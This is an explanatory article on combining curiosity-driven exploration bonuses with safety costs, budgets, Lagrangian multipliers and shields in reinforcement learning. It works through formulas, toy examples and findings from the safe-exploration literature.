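# Curiosity rewards under safety constraints and shields in reinforcement learning

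## What are curiosity rewards, safety costs and shields?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward that measures how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Because it learns only from what it tries, it has to try actions whose outcomes it does not know. Researchers often encourage this with a curiosity reward, which is extra reward for reaching situations that are new or hard to predict. A mistake in a video game loses a life at worst, but a mistake by a physical robot can wreck the machine or injure a bystander. A second line of research therefore adds safety costs, which record harm separately from reward, and shields, which block dangerous actions before the robot carries them out.

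### The agent and its task

In one kind of reinforcement learning task, a small wheeled robot has to cross a room to a marked goal, with hazard zones on the floor in between. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a suite of simulated tasks for testing safe learning methods, includes such a task. At each time step the robot is in some state (its position and speed, its distance from nearby objects) and the agent picks an action (how hard to drive, which way to turn). The rule that picks actions is the policy, written π. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards.

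Reinforcement learning is usually formalized as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The agent does not know these probabilities in advance, so it learns how the world works while searching for the policy with the highest expected return.

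Many tasks give reward only rarely. Achiam's example is a household robot that has to set a table. Checking whether the table is set is easy, but scoring every movement along the way is not, so the natural reward is zero until the job is done. Standard learning methods can't learn from zero reward alone. Policy gradient methods, for example, make actions more probable when they led to high return, so if every episode so far has returned zero, the update is zero and the policy doesn't change. Random actions are very unlikely to reach a distant goal. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, add that random exploration on a real robot can repeatedly take the same unsafe action.

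### Four kinds of exploration bonus

The remedy is to change what the agent maximises. At each step it trains on

r + βb

where r is the task reward, b is the exploration bonus and β is a weight that sets how much the bonus counts. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) uses this form to compare methods on Atari games. The environment supplies r. The agent computes b itself, from its own record of what it has seen, and there are several ways to do so.

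The oldest idea is to count. If N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, the bonus is

b = 1/√N(s, a)

which is 1 after one try, 0.1 after a hundred and 0.01 after ten thousand. The square root comes from statistics, because the error bars on an estimated average shrink at that rate. Counting fails when the agent almost never sees the same state twice, as with camera images. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, therefore train a model that assigns a probability to each image, and look at how far that probability rises after one more sighting, from p to p′. A small rise means that the image is already familiar. The formula N̂ = p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p) turns the rise into a "pseudo-count", which then takes the place of N. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where most earlier agents scored close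 to zero, their agent learned within 50 million frames to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms of the first level.

A different bonus pays for surprise. The agent trains a model to predict the next state, and the bonus is the size of the model's error:

b = ½‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is a list of features of the state that actually followed, and φ̂(s′) is the prediction. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, explain why raw pixels make bad features. The pixels of leaves moving in a breeze, or of a television showing white noise, are impossible to predict, so an agent that watches either would collect the bonus forever. They instead learn features by training a network to guess which action led from one state to the next, which gives the network no reason to represent the moving leaves. This does not help when the agent's own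 action produces the noise, for instance when it holds the television's remote control.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, close that gap by training several prediction models instead of one (five in their experiments), each from a different starting point and on a different random sample of the data. The bonus is the spread of their predictions,

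b = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

where fᵢ is the prediction of model i, f̄ is the average prediction and k is the number of models. Where data are plentiful the models agree. Where the next state is truly random, all of them settle on the same average, so the spread still falls, although each model's error stays high. The formula also contains no s′, which means that the agent can work out the bonus before it acts. The method ran on a real robot arm, and *InDRiVE* (2025) applies the same measure to a driving agent.

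The last kind looks at the policy as a whole. Let μ(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s; together with the same shares for actions, this is the policy's occupancy measure. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, look for the policy with the highest entropy,

H = −Σ μ(s) log μ(s)

which is zero if the agent never leaves one state and greatest if it divides its time evenly among all of them. To get there, the algorithm repeatedly estimates μ for the policies found so far, pays more reward for the states they visit least, trains a new policy on that reward and adds it to the mixture.

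All of these bonuses are attempts to measure epistemic uncertainty (σ), which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. Randomness in the world does not shrink with more data, so a bonus that also measures it, such as plain prediction error, can stay high forever. At the start of training every count is near zero and every model is untrained, so b is large almost everywhere. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) argue in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that b should fade afterwards, because an agent that maximises r + βb is solving a slightly different problem from the one its designers set, and a lasting bonus can pull the final policy away from the best one. Designers can shrink β on a schedule or choose a b that falls to zero by itself. Caron and colleagues prove that information gain, the drop in uncertainty about the world's parameters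 after one more observation, falls to zero in this way. A bonus can also fade too fast. Bellemare and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus shrinking as quickly as 1/N can guarantee near-optimal learning.

### Costs and budgets

A safety cost c is a second signal alongside the reward. For the wheeled robot it might be 1 for every time step inside a hazard zone and 0 otherwise. CRAX has costs for entering hazards, for exceeding a speed limit, for rising above a height, for touching the ground with a forbidden limb and for leaving a permitted area. The budget d is the most cost that a policy may incur per episode in expectation, and Tomilin and colleagues set it at 25. An MDP with a cost and a budget is a constrained MDP, a framework that Achiam traces to a 1999 book by Altman. The problem is then to

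maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d

where E is the average over many episodes and each sum runs over the steps of an episode. A policy that meets the condition is feasible. Adding curiosity replaces r with r + βb and leaves the condition as it was.

Achiam gives two reasons not to simply subtract the cost from the reward. First, nobody can tell before training what size of penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to accept the harm, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy does not ensure safety during training.

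That second reason matters more for a curious agent than for most agents. Tomilin and colleagues judge a method mainly by its final policy's average results over 128 test episodes. They separately track constraint violation during training, which is the cost above the budget in the policies the agent runs while it learns. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter requirement that the policy of every episode, including the first, must have an expected cost within d. Few methods meet this requirement. In the table of algorithms in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024), only one of those that learn by interaction under an expected-cost budget has a guarantee that covers training.

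### What exactly the limit limits

A policy can stay within a budget on expected cost and still enter a hazard zone in every episode. Suppose the robot's policy takes a short cut through a hazard zone and spends 20 steps there per episode. Its expected cost is 20, so it is feasible under a budget of 25, but it would violate a rule that forbids hazard zones at every step, with 20 violations per episode. Another policy might avoid the hazard in 99 episodes out of 100 and get stuck in it for 50 steps in the remaining one. Its expected cost is 0.5 and its probability of harm is 1%, but it also breaks the step-by-step rule.

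Safety constraints can set at least three kinds of limit. A limit on expected episode cost bounds the average cost across episodes. A limit on the probability of harm, called a joint chance constraint in control engineering, bounds the share of episodes in which the robot ever enters an unsafe state. A per-step limit bounds the cost at every step, and in its strict form it must hold with certainty. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies limits that must hold with certainty even during training, and mentions planetary exploration and healthcare as uses. Wachi and colleagues observe that such strict limits usually lead to lower reward. According to Tomilin and colleagues, limits on expected cost remain the most common in practice.

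Some of these promises can be converted into others. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode keeps the probability of harm at or below 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its cost function on this fact. The result is exact when later steps count as much as earlier ones, and has a small error when the agent discounts the future. The conversion works in only one direction, because a policy that meets the 1% limit can still exceed the budget. The policy that gets stuck once in a hundred episodes has a 1% probability of harm, but its 0.5 expected unsafe steps are fifty times that budget.

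Wachi and colleagues describe another conversion, for a budget that must hold in every episode and not just on average. The agent tracks how much of the budget is left, and the cost of each step may not exceed that amount. If a robot has used 20 of its 25 units, its next step can cost at most 5.

### Where safety can enter

Designers can address safety at three points, one of which is the objective. A learning algorithm can add a penalty on cost, weighted by an adjustable multiplier λ, and raise λ whenever the agent exceeds its cost limit. This needs no prior model of the room, but the robot has to drive into hazards before λ rises, and the algorithm doesn't block any particular action.

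Safety can also be built into the estimates an agent uses to plan. A pessimistic cost estimate takes the upper end of the plausible range, so little-tried behaviour counts as dangerous until data show otherwise. Vignola and colleagues illustrate a version of this with a car that must reach a goal among tyres without knowing exactly how it responds to the controls. The algorithm samples several plausible versions of the car's dynamics, simulates each candidate policy in all of them, and accepts only a policy that stays within a tightened cost limit in every one. As data accumulate, the versions become more alike and the algorithm can accept bolder routes. The method requires enough prior knowledge to certify at least one safe policy before any data exist. Vignola and colleagues state that without such knowledge the problem is generally ill-posed.

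Shields and safety filters act just before the robot moves. A shield removes or replaces discrete actions, such as turning left or going forward, that a model of the environment predicts are too risky. A safety filter changes a continuous action, such as a steering angle, as little as possible to satisfy a safety condition. Both can work from the first step of the first episode, regardless of which action the policy proposes or how large its bonus is. However, their effectiveness depends on the quality of the model or condition they use.

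### Why curiosity and safety conflict

An action that the agent has hardly tried has a small N, which gives it a large bonus but also leaves wide error bars on its cost. The actions with the largest bonuses are therefore the ones whose safety is hardest to judge, especially at the start of training, when the agent knows little about almost every action. None of the four bonus formulas contains the cost c, so the agent earns the same bonus for an unexplored corner with a charging point as for an unexplored corner with a flight of stairs.

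If hazards cover 5 of the 100 equal squares of a floor, a policy that maximises entropy by dividing its time evenly among the squares spends 5% of its steps in hazards. In an episode of 1,000 steps, that is a safety cost of 50, twice the CRAX budget.

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) observed the conflict in *From Curiosity to Competence*, using a small grid world with walls, slippery ice and lava that ended the episode. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for information gain discovered more of the grid than any other agent. It also died often, because it kept returning to the ice to learn to predict it and slid into the lava. Another agent was rewarded only for empowerment, a measure of how much control its actions give it over what happens next. It never died, but it also never left its starting state. An agent rewarded with the sum of the two explored most of the grid with fewer deaths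 per discovery. The experiment had only five runs per agent and no cost signal or budget, and the benefit of the sum was weaker when the agent had to learn its own representation of the world from pixels. Still, it shows both failures, and the second suggests that caution alone is not enough.

A few tries also don't settle whether an action is safe. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) points out that an unsafe action can show no variation in cost until a rare, high-cost outcome occurs. If a manoeuvre makes the robot crash once in a hundred tries, the first ten tries will include no crash about nine times out of ten. The paper's algorithm therefore uses the observed variance to tune the exploration bonus for reward, but not to bound the cost.

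## What changes when curiosity is in the objective and safety is a budget?

The usual way to combine curiosity with a safety budget is to add the exploration bonus to the objective of a constrained MDP and leave the constraint alone. For an agent with a task, the problem is then to

maximise E[Σ (r + βb)] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d

An agent can also explore before anyone has given it a task, so that it has useful experience when one arrives. It then has no r. A common objective in that case is the entropy H of its occupancy measure μ:

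maximise H(μ) subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d

Adding curiosity to the objective doesn't change the safety constraint. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) argues that keeping reward and cost separate stops an agent from making up for harmful behaviour with high reward. A curiosity bonus can't make up for it either, so if the budget is 10, a policy with an expected cost of 11 is unacceptable however large its bonus.

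### Why β does not change which policies are feasible

In an episode of T steps, expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of the shares of time μ(s, a) that make up the policy's occupancy measure:

E[Σ r] = T Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a)

E[Σ c] = T Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a)

Some combinations of shares are impossible. An agent can't spend time in a room it never enters, so the time in each state has to match how often the agent arrives there. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) describes the possible combinations as a convex region, which has flat sides if there are finitely many states and actions. The budget cuts this region with one more flat side. A constrained MDP is therefore a linear program, the problem of maximizing a weighted sum over a region with flat sides.

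The weight β appears only in the sum that the agent maximises, not in the budget or the conditions that determine which shares are possible. Changing β can therefore move the best point within the region, but it doesn't change the region. This is also true when b itself fades during training.

### Three rooms

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, and the agent can divide them freely among three rooms. Each step has these values:

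| Room | Task reward r | Bonus b | Cost c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The budget is 10. At β = 1, a step is worth 1.1 in A, 0.5 in B and 2 in C. The best plan is to spend 10 steps in C, which uses up the budget, and the other 90 in A. At β = 2, the values rise to 1.2, 1 and 4. This makes C much more attractive, but the best plan stays the same.

Raising β, the weight on curiosity, does change how much the agent would gain from one more unit of budget. With that unit, it could move one step from A to C. This gains 2 − 1.1 = 0.9 at β = 1 and 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 at β = 2, more than three times as much.

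With a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost instead of a budget, a step in C at β = 1 is worth 2 − 1 = 1, slightly less than a step in A, so the agent never enters C. At β = 2, a step in C is worth 4 − 1 = 3, so the agent spends all 100 steps there and incurs ten times the cost the budget allowed. The switch happens between β = 1.05 and β = 1.06.

| β | Best plan with a budget of 10 | Price of cost | Best plan with a fixed penalty of 1 |
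|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 in A | 0 | 100 in A |
| 1 | 90 in A, 10 in C | 0.9 | 100 in A |
| 2 | 90 in A, 10 in C | 2.8 | 100 in C |
| 3 | 90 in B, 10 in C | 4.5 | 100 in C |

A fixed penalty deters the agent least when its curiosity bonuses are largest. If β stays at 1 but every bonus starts at twice its value in the table and then fades to that value, the agent starts training under the conditions of the β = 2 row and ends under those of the β = 1 row. With the fixed penalty, it would spend all its time in C at first and none by the end. Anyone who looked only at the final policy would miss the early time in C and think that the penalty had worked.

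A safety budget does not prevent curiosity from distracting the agent from its task. In the last row, where β = 3, a step in B is worth more than a step in A, so the agent stays within the budget but earns no task reward. Two methods address this by constraining curiosity with task reward. EIPO (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022, *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*) requires the agent to earn as much task reward as the best policy trained on task reward alone would earn. CIM (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *Constrained Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*) requires at least the best task reward so far. Neither method includes a safety cost, so a harmful policy that scores well on the task satisfies both constraints.

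### Why a fixed penalty gives all or nothing

A designer who knew the break-even penalty at β = 1 could set the penalty to exactly 0.9, but that would not solve the problem either. A step in C would then be worth 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, the same as a step in A, so every way of dividing the time between the two rooms would score 110. The plan with 10 steps in C would therefore tie for best with the plan with 100.

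This happens because the possible plans form a triangle whose corners are "all A", "all B" and "all C", and a weighted sum over a triangle is always highest at a corner, or tied along an edge. The budget cuts off the C corner and creates two new ones, with 10 steps in C and 90 in either A or B. A penalty changes the weights but not the triangle, so the plan the designer wants is never the single best one.

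Moskovitz and colleagues call the general mistake the "scalarization fallacy": finding the right penalty weights, folding them into one fixed reward and solving the resulting ordinary MDP. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that is deterministic, but some constrained MDPs require a policy that chooses at random. In the three rooms, an agent that makes the same choice at every step spends either 0 or 100 steps in C. To average 10 without counting its steps, it must have a 10% chance of entering C at each step. About four episodes in ten will then go over 10 steps. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses such overruns by limiting how much of the budget each action can use, based on the remaining budget and the number of steps left.

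*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that with the right penalty weight, the penalized problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. In the three rooms, the best penalized score is 110, and adding back 0.9 × 10 for the budget gives 119, which is what the plan with 10 steps in C earns. But matching the optimal value doesn't guarantee that the penalized problem leads to the desired policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted combination of the rewards does. Its solution is to give the policy the current penalty weight as an input and to keep adjusting that weight while the policy runs. The agent in the three rooms would go to C when the weight was below 0.9 and to A when it was above.

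The same problem arises outside reinforcement learning. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of minimising cos x while keeping sin x below some limit between 0 and 1, for x between 0 and π/2. Every penalty below 1 leads to the largest possible violation, and every penalty above 1 pushes sin x all the way to zero, which gives the worst possible value of cos x. The paper also describes a case where at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. Finding a penalty that achieved this without removing far too many took seven complete training runs. With a curious robot, each of those runs could do damage, and changing the bonus would mean repeating the search, because the right penalty depends on β.

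Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences and that constrained problems can be hard to solve, but they object to using penalties for non-negotiable requirements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even a penalty of 100 per collision can be too small if the agent expects more reward elsewhere. An exploration bonus adds to the reward it can expect. Budgets also make accountability easier, because raising a budget from 10 to 20 openly permits more harm, whereas lowering a penalty from 1 to 0.5 can pass for routine tuning.

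### When the agent enforces the budget only approximately

The claim that β has no effect on safety limits assumes an exact solution, which practical algorithms rarely find. Suppose the penalty is zero within the budget and the square of the excess above it. At β = 1, the agent gains 0.9 for each extra step in C, so the best plan has 10.45 steps there. At β = 2, the best plan has 11.4. This is much better than all or nothing, but the amount of harm now depends on β.

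An adjustable multiplier has a similar weakness. If the multiplier is 0.9 when β rises to 2, room C looks better than room A until the multiplier reaches 2.8.

Errors in estimating cost also matter more when the agent is curious. If it estimates that a step in C costs 0.5 when the true cost is 1, it will plan 20 steps there and incur twice the budget. At β = 0 the same error would be harmless, because the agent would have no reason to enter C. Curiosity leaves the budget and the set of feasible policies unchanged, but it moves the agent to the edge of that set, where any underestimate of cost leads to a violation.

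*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds a weighted intrinsic cost to the ordinary cost in the constraint to reduce violations. A larger weight leaves fewer feasible policies.

### Exploring without a task

With no task, the three-room agent would ideally spend 33 steps in each room, which would use 33 units of the safety budget. With a budget of 10, the best plan is 45 steps in A, 45 in B and 10 in C. Because entropy is a curved function, penalties work better here than with a weighted sum. If the agent is penalized in proportion to the share of its time in C, a penalty coefficient of 1.5 produces the 10 steps that the budget allows, while a coefficient of 1 produces about 16 and a coefficient of 2 about 6. A wrong coefficient still gives the wrong level of safety, but the plan no longer jumps from one extreme to the other.

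*CEM* (Yang and Spaan, 2023) presents a practical algorithm for this problem, Constrained Entropy Maximization. In each round, the current policy runs a batch of episodes. The algorithm compares their average cost with the budget and raises or lowers a multiplier called the safety weight. It then estimates the entropy from the distance between each visited state and its k-th nearest neighbour among the other visited states. Large distances mean that the visits are well spread out, and the estimate doesn't require a model of every state's probability. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase entropy minus weighted cost, and ends the round when the distribution of visited states has moved too far from the one that produced the data.

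The algorithm measures cost in two ways. Yang and Spaan argue that a real budget, such as an electric car's battery, should count every unit of cost equally. Because sums over long episodes are noisy and make training unstable, they update the policy with discounted costs, in which later steps count for less, and update the safety weight with the undiscounted total. They show that using discounted costs for the policy leaves the solution approximately unchanged when episodes are long compared with the discount horizon.

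The algorithm was tested on five simulated tasks, with ten runs each. The simplest task, with two state variables, was a flat area with a hazard in the middle. Two others added forbidden regions to the classic problems of driving a car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. In the hardest two, a point robot had to avoid a vase and several hazards (36 variables), and a car had to avoid fixed and moving obstacles (56 variables). Each unsafe interaction incurred a cost of 1.

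An algorithm that maximised entropy without a constraint explored well but broke the safety limit in every task. Two versions of a constrained algorithm that rewarded random actions, one with an added novelty bonus, ended up safe but explored poorly in three of the five tasks. Only Constrained Entropy Maximization explored widely and finished within the limit.

Yang and Spaan then used the exploration policies to guide agents learning a real task. The unconstrained policy helped its agent gain reward quickly, without clearly making it safer than learning from scratch. A safe policy that explored little kept its agent safe, but the agent earned less reward than one with no guide. The policy from Constrained Entropy Maximization led to both quick learning and safe training.

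This makes the second stage of learning safer, but the safety weight, like any multiplier, cannot prevent the earliest violations in the first stage. The algorithm would therefore fit best where the first stage can run in a simulator. Provably safe exploration without rewards exists, but it needs stronger assumptions.

### Guarantees for the final policy

*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) classifies Constrained Entropy Maximization as a heuristic without convergence guarantees. Yang and Spaan do give a convergence bound, but they use it to show that the safety weight ends up near its best value, and it relies on a convexity condition that their objective does not always meet. Wolf and colleagues wanted a guarantee about the policy itself.

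Entropy makes this difficult. Most reinforcement learning algorithms use the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the reward for the current step plus the expected value of the next state. This works when the reward for a step depends only on that step, but under an entropy objective it also depends on everything else the policy does. Each extra visit to a place adds roughly −log μ to the entropy, where μ is the fraction of time the policy spends there. A visit to room B is worth about 3.0 to a policy that spends 5% of its time there and about 0.7 to one that spends half its time there, so no fixed table of rewards can represent its value.

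Wolf and colleagues' Policy Gradient Penalty method recomputes the table after every update. It runs a batch of episodes, estimates the occupancy measure from them, and calculates how much the objective would change if the policy spent slightly more time on each action in each state. It then uses these numbers as temporary rewards, or pseudo-rewards, for one ordinary policy gradient step.

The objective is entropy minus a fixed weight κ times the squared excess over the limit. Although κ is fixed, the marginal penalty is zero within the limit and rises in proportion to the excess beyond it. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism.

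The main theoretical result covers the last policy that training produces (the last iterate), while many earlier guarantees cover only the average over all policies. Suppose half of the policies in training spend 20 steps in room C and half spend none. The average is 10, which is within the budget, but the final policy may be one of those that spend 20. Averaging the policies afterwards is impractical because averaging neural networks' parameters does not average their behaviour.

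Moskovitz and colleagues saw this in a simulated walker that had to keep its height below a limit. The results looked stable when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the walker switched between walking normally and lying on the ground.

Wolf and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions and under some technical conditions, the final policy is within ε of the best possible entropy and exceeds the limit by at most ε, both in expectation. The required number of episodes grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error could take 64 times as many. They consider this estimate too pessimistic, and their experiments worked with far smaller batches than the theory requires. A small violation is still possible, for the same reason that the three-room agent with a squared penalty settles at 10.45 steps.

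One experiment compared Policy Gradient Penalty with a method that adjusts a multiplier, in a grid world with four holes in the middle. The multiplier method used the best settings found in a search. Each step in a hole had a cost of 50, every other step had a cost of −0.001, and the limit on the average cost was zero, which permits about 2 steps in a hole per 100,000. Over the last 1,000 rounds of training, 92% of the policies from Policy Gradient Penalty were within 0.01 of the limit, compared with 51% for the multiplier method, whose cost kept swinging above and below the limit.

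In a second experiment, the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart without moving the cart too far to either side. The proof does not cover this task because its states and actions are continuous. In the last 500 rounds, 94% of the policies were within 0.01 of the limit, compared with 53% for the multiplier method. The pole stayed up for more than 60 steps in 86% of cases, compared with 42%.

The method was not very sensitive to κ. Once κ was large enough to enforce the limit, raising it further mostly slowed training. In the grid world, training took about 5,000 rounds at κ = 1 and 10,000 at κ = 100. The scale of the cost mattered more. When Wolf and colleagues reduced the cost of a hole from 50 to 2, they needed a larger κ for similar results.

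These percentages describe late training. Early on, the method has the same weakness as Constrained Entropy Maximization, because the penalty is zero until a batch of episodes has exceeded the limit.

### Several agents with one budget

Teams of agents need exploration even more, since some tasks give no reward until several agents do the right thing together. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini et al., 2024) introduces E2C, which adds an exploration bonus to a standard multi-agent algorithm with cost multipliers. The bonus is either 1 divided by the number of times the agent has made similar observations in the episode, or log(D + 1), where D is the distance to the k-th nearest earlier observation.

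They contrast this bonus with policy entropy, a more common way to encourage exploration that rewards an agent for choosing its actions more randomly. Random actions are a problem when the safety limit is tight. A robot close to a teammate has to steer away every time, but a reward for randomness pushes it to sometimes steer towards the teammate. A bonus for new observations does not do this, because an agent can reach new places without acting randomly.

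In one set of tests, six to ten simulated rovers had to gather at points of interest, three or four at a time, without colliding. E2C earned about as much reward as an unconstrained algorithm, at about half the cost. Because E2C adds both a bonus and a constraint, that comparison doesn't separate their effects. A test with six rovers and a very tight cost limit of 2 separates them better. The constrained algorithm with policy entropy performed worst, and its multipliers kept growing because it never met the limit. The constrained algorithm with no entropy term had a slightly lower cost than E2C but earned much less reward, so in this test the bonus improved performance but did not reduce harm.

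Aydeniz and colleagues also compared a separate limit for each agent with one limit for the whole team. The team limit gave better results as the number of rovers grew, and the two performed about equally with an unpredictable opponent. In the games with an opponent, constrained agents without the observation bonus often learned early in training to stand still, so they avoided collisions but failed the task.

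## How does the multiplier trade curiosity against cost, and why does it lag?

A fixed penalty has to be right before training begins. Lagrangian methods let the penalty change while the agent learns. They combine the objective and the budget in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[Σ (r + βb)] − λ(E[Σ c] − d)

The multiplier λ is the amount by which L falls for each unit of cost. L can stand in for the constrained problem because of what happens when we minimize it over λ ≥ 0 for a fixed policy. If the policy exceeds the budget, raising λ lowers L without limit. If the policy is feasible, L is smallest at λ = 0, where only reward and curiosity are left. The policy that maximizes this minimum is therefore the best feasible policy.

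Practical algorithms search for it with two alternating updates. Researchers call these algorithms primal-dual methods because the policy is the "primal" variable and λ is the "dual" one.

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy with any ordinary reinforcement learning method, using r + βb − λc as the reward.
2. Measure the policy's expected cost J and change λ to max(0, λ + η(J − d)), where η is a step size.

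The first update trades curiosity against cost. In the three-room example, entering C at β = 1 was worthwhile only if the multiplier was below 0.9. The second update corrects the multiplier only after a policy has run and incurred its cost.

### How much excess cost a price requires

As long as λ stays above zero, each update adds η times the excess cost to it. Adding up K updates gives

Σ (Jₖ − d) = (λ_K − λ₀)/η

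so the summed excess cost equals the change in λ divided by the step size. This is true whichever method trains the policy. If λ starts at zero and the right price is λ*, the agent's policies must exceed the budget by a net total of λ*/η before the price is right.

Suppose an agent spends a fraction x of its time in a risky area, and the area becomes less interesting the longer it stays, so that the visit is worth bx − x²/2. The cost is 100x per episode. The agent then maximises bx − x²/2 − 100λx, which gives

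x = b − 100λ

Let the budget be 25, b = 0.8 and η = 0.00002, with λ starting at 0.

| Policy | λ | Time in the area | Cost | Excess | Total excess so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 80 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 0.00110 | 69% | 69 | 44 | 99 |
| 3 | 0.00198 | 60.2% | 60.2 | 35.2 | 134.2 |
| 10 | 0.00476 | 32.4% | 32.4 | 7.4 | 245.5 |
| 20 | 0.00542 | 25.8% | 25.8 | 0.8 | 271.8 |

Each excess is 80% of the one before, so the total approaches 55/0.2 = 275. The formula gives the same total, since cost meets the budget when x = 0.25, which requires λ = 0.0055, and 0.0055/0.00002 = 275. If the agent runs 20 episodes to measure each policy's cost, the actual total excess is 20 times as large, or 5,500 units.

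A stronger bonus raises the total overshoot of the budget. At b = 1, the right value of the multiplier λ is 0.0075 and the total overshoot is 375. Starting λ higher reduces the overshoot. With b = 0.8 and λ starting at 0.003, the total is 125. But the designer would have to guess the starting value, and the right guess depends on the bonus. If λ started at 0.008, the agent would at first avoid the area completely and leave 125 units of budget unused before λ came down.

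A larger step size also helps, up to η = 0.0001, where λ reaches the right value in one update and the total is 55. Above that, the multiplier overshoots. No step size can do better when λ starts at zero, because the first policy runs before the first update.

Real agents overshoot sooner, because they need many updates to respond to a new multiplier value. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) compares the multiplier update to integral control, a rule from control engineering that responds to the running sum of past errors. The multiplier rises while cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as cost returns to the limit. By then it is too high, so cost falls well below the limit, the multiplier drops, and cost climbs again. In this cycle, the multiplier lags cost by a quarter of a period. Convergence proofs usually require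 the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which makes the delay worse.

### When the bonus fades

The agent in the example eventually settles at a cost of 25 with λ = 0.0055. If its bonus b then decays from 0.8 to 0.25, the agent would spend only a quarter of its time in the area even with no penalty on cost, so λ should fall to zero. By the same formula, that drop of 0.0055 requires the policies to stay under the budget by a total of 275.

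If b falls by 0.0055 per update over 100 updates, λ always lags slightly. The agent's cost settles at about 22.25, and the shortfall of 2.75 per policy eventually adds up to 275. If the bonus disappears all at once, the agent stays out of the area entirely for seven policies and then slowly returns. In both cases, the agent is too bold while curiosity is strong and becomes too cautious after it fades.

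The signed total is now 275 − 275 = 0, so the average cost over training exactly equals the limit. That average doesn't show that the first policy's cost was more than three times the limit.

Many theoretical guarantees also let safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones. The usual proof shows that λ can't grow beyond some maximum, so the net excess can't exceed that maximum divided by η. The average excess per policy therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of policies grows. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that an algorithm could get a perfect score of zero on this measure while being unsafe in every second episode. The paper gives the example of driving, where being too careful in one episode doesn't undo a crash into a wall in the one before.

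The same cancellation affects regret, the measure of lost reward. An unsafe policy can earn more reward than the best safe one, which counts as negative regret and offsets the losses of other policies. In Müller and colleagues' simulations, the ordinary primal-dual algorithm did better than their own on the measures that allow cancellation, although its policies kept breaking the limit throughout the run.

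### Bounds that rule out cancellation

The alternative is to count only the positive part of each excess:

Strong violation = Σ max(0, Jₖ − d)

In the example, this stays at 275 after the bonus fades. Strong regret counts lost reward in the same way. Efroni and colleagues proposed both measures in 2020, along with an algorithm that keeps them low. The algorithm solves a linear program over occupancy measures, which is too slow for large problems. Three later papers obtained bounds for faster methods that use multipliers. In the table, T is the number of episodes, and the bounds omit constants and logarithms.

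| Method | Strong violation | Strong regret | Does the guarantee cover the final policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | T^0.93 | T^0.93 | Yes |
| Stradi and colleagues | √T | √T | No, only the average |
| Zuo and colleagues | Constant | T^(5/6) | Yes |

Müller and colleagues damp the oscillations by adding two terms to the Lagrangian. One rewards the policy for random actions and the other pulls λ towards zero. The resulting bound is the first of its kind for a primal-dual method, but it is weak. Violation per episode shrinks as T^−0.07, so halving it would take about 20,000 times as many episodes. The algorithm did better than the bound in simulations with hand-picked settings.

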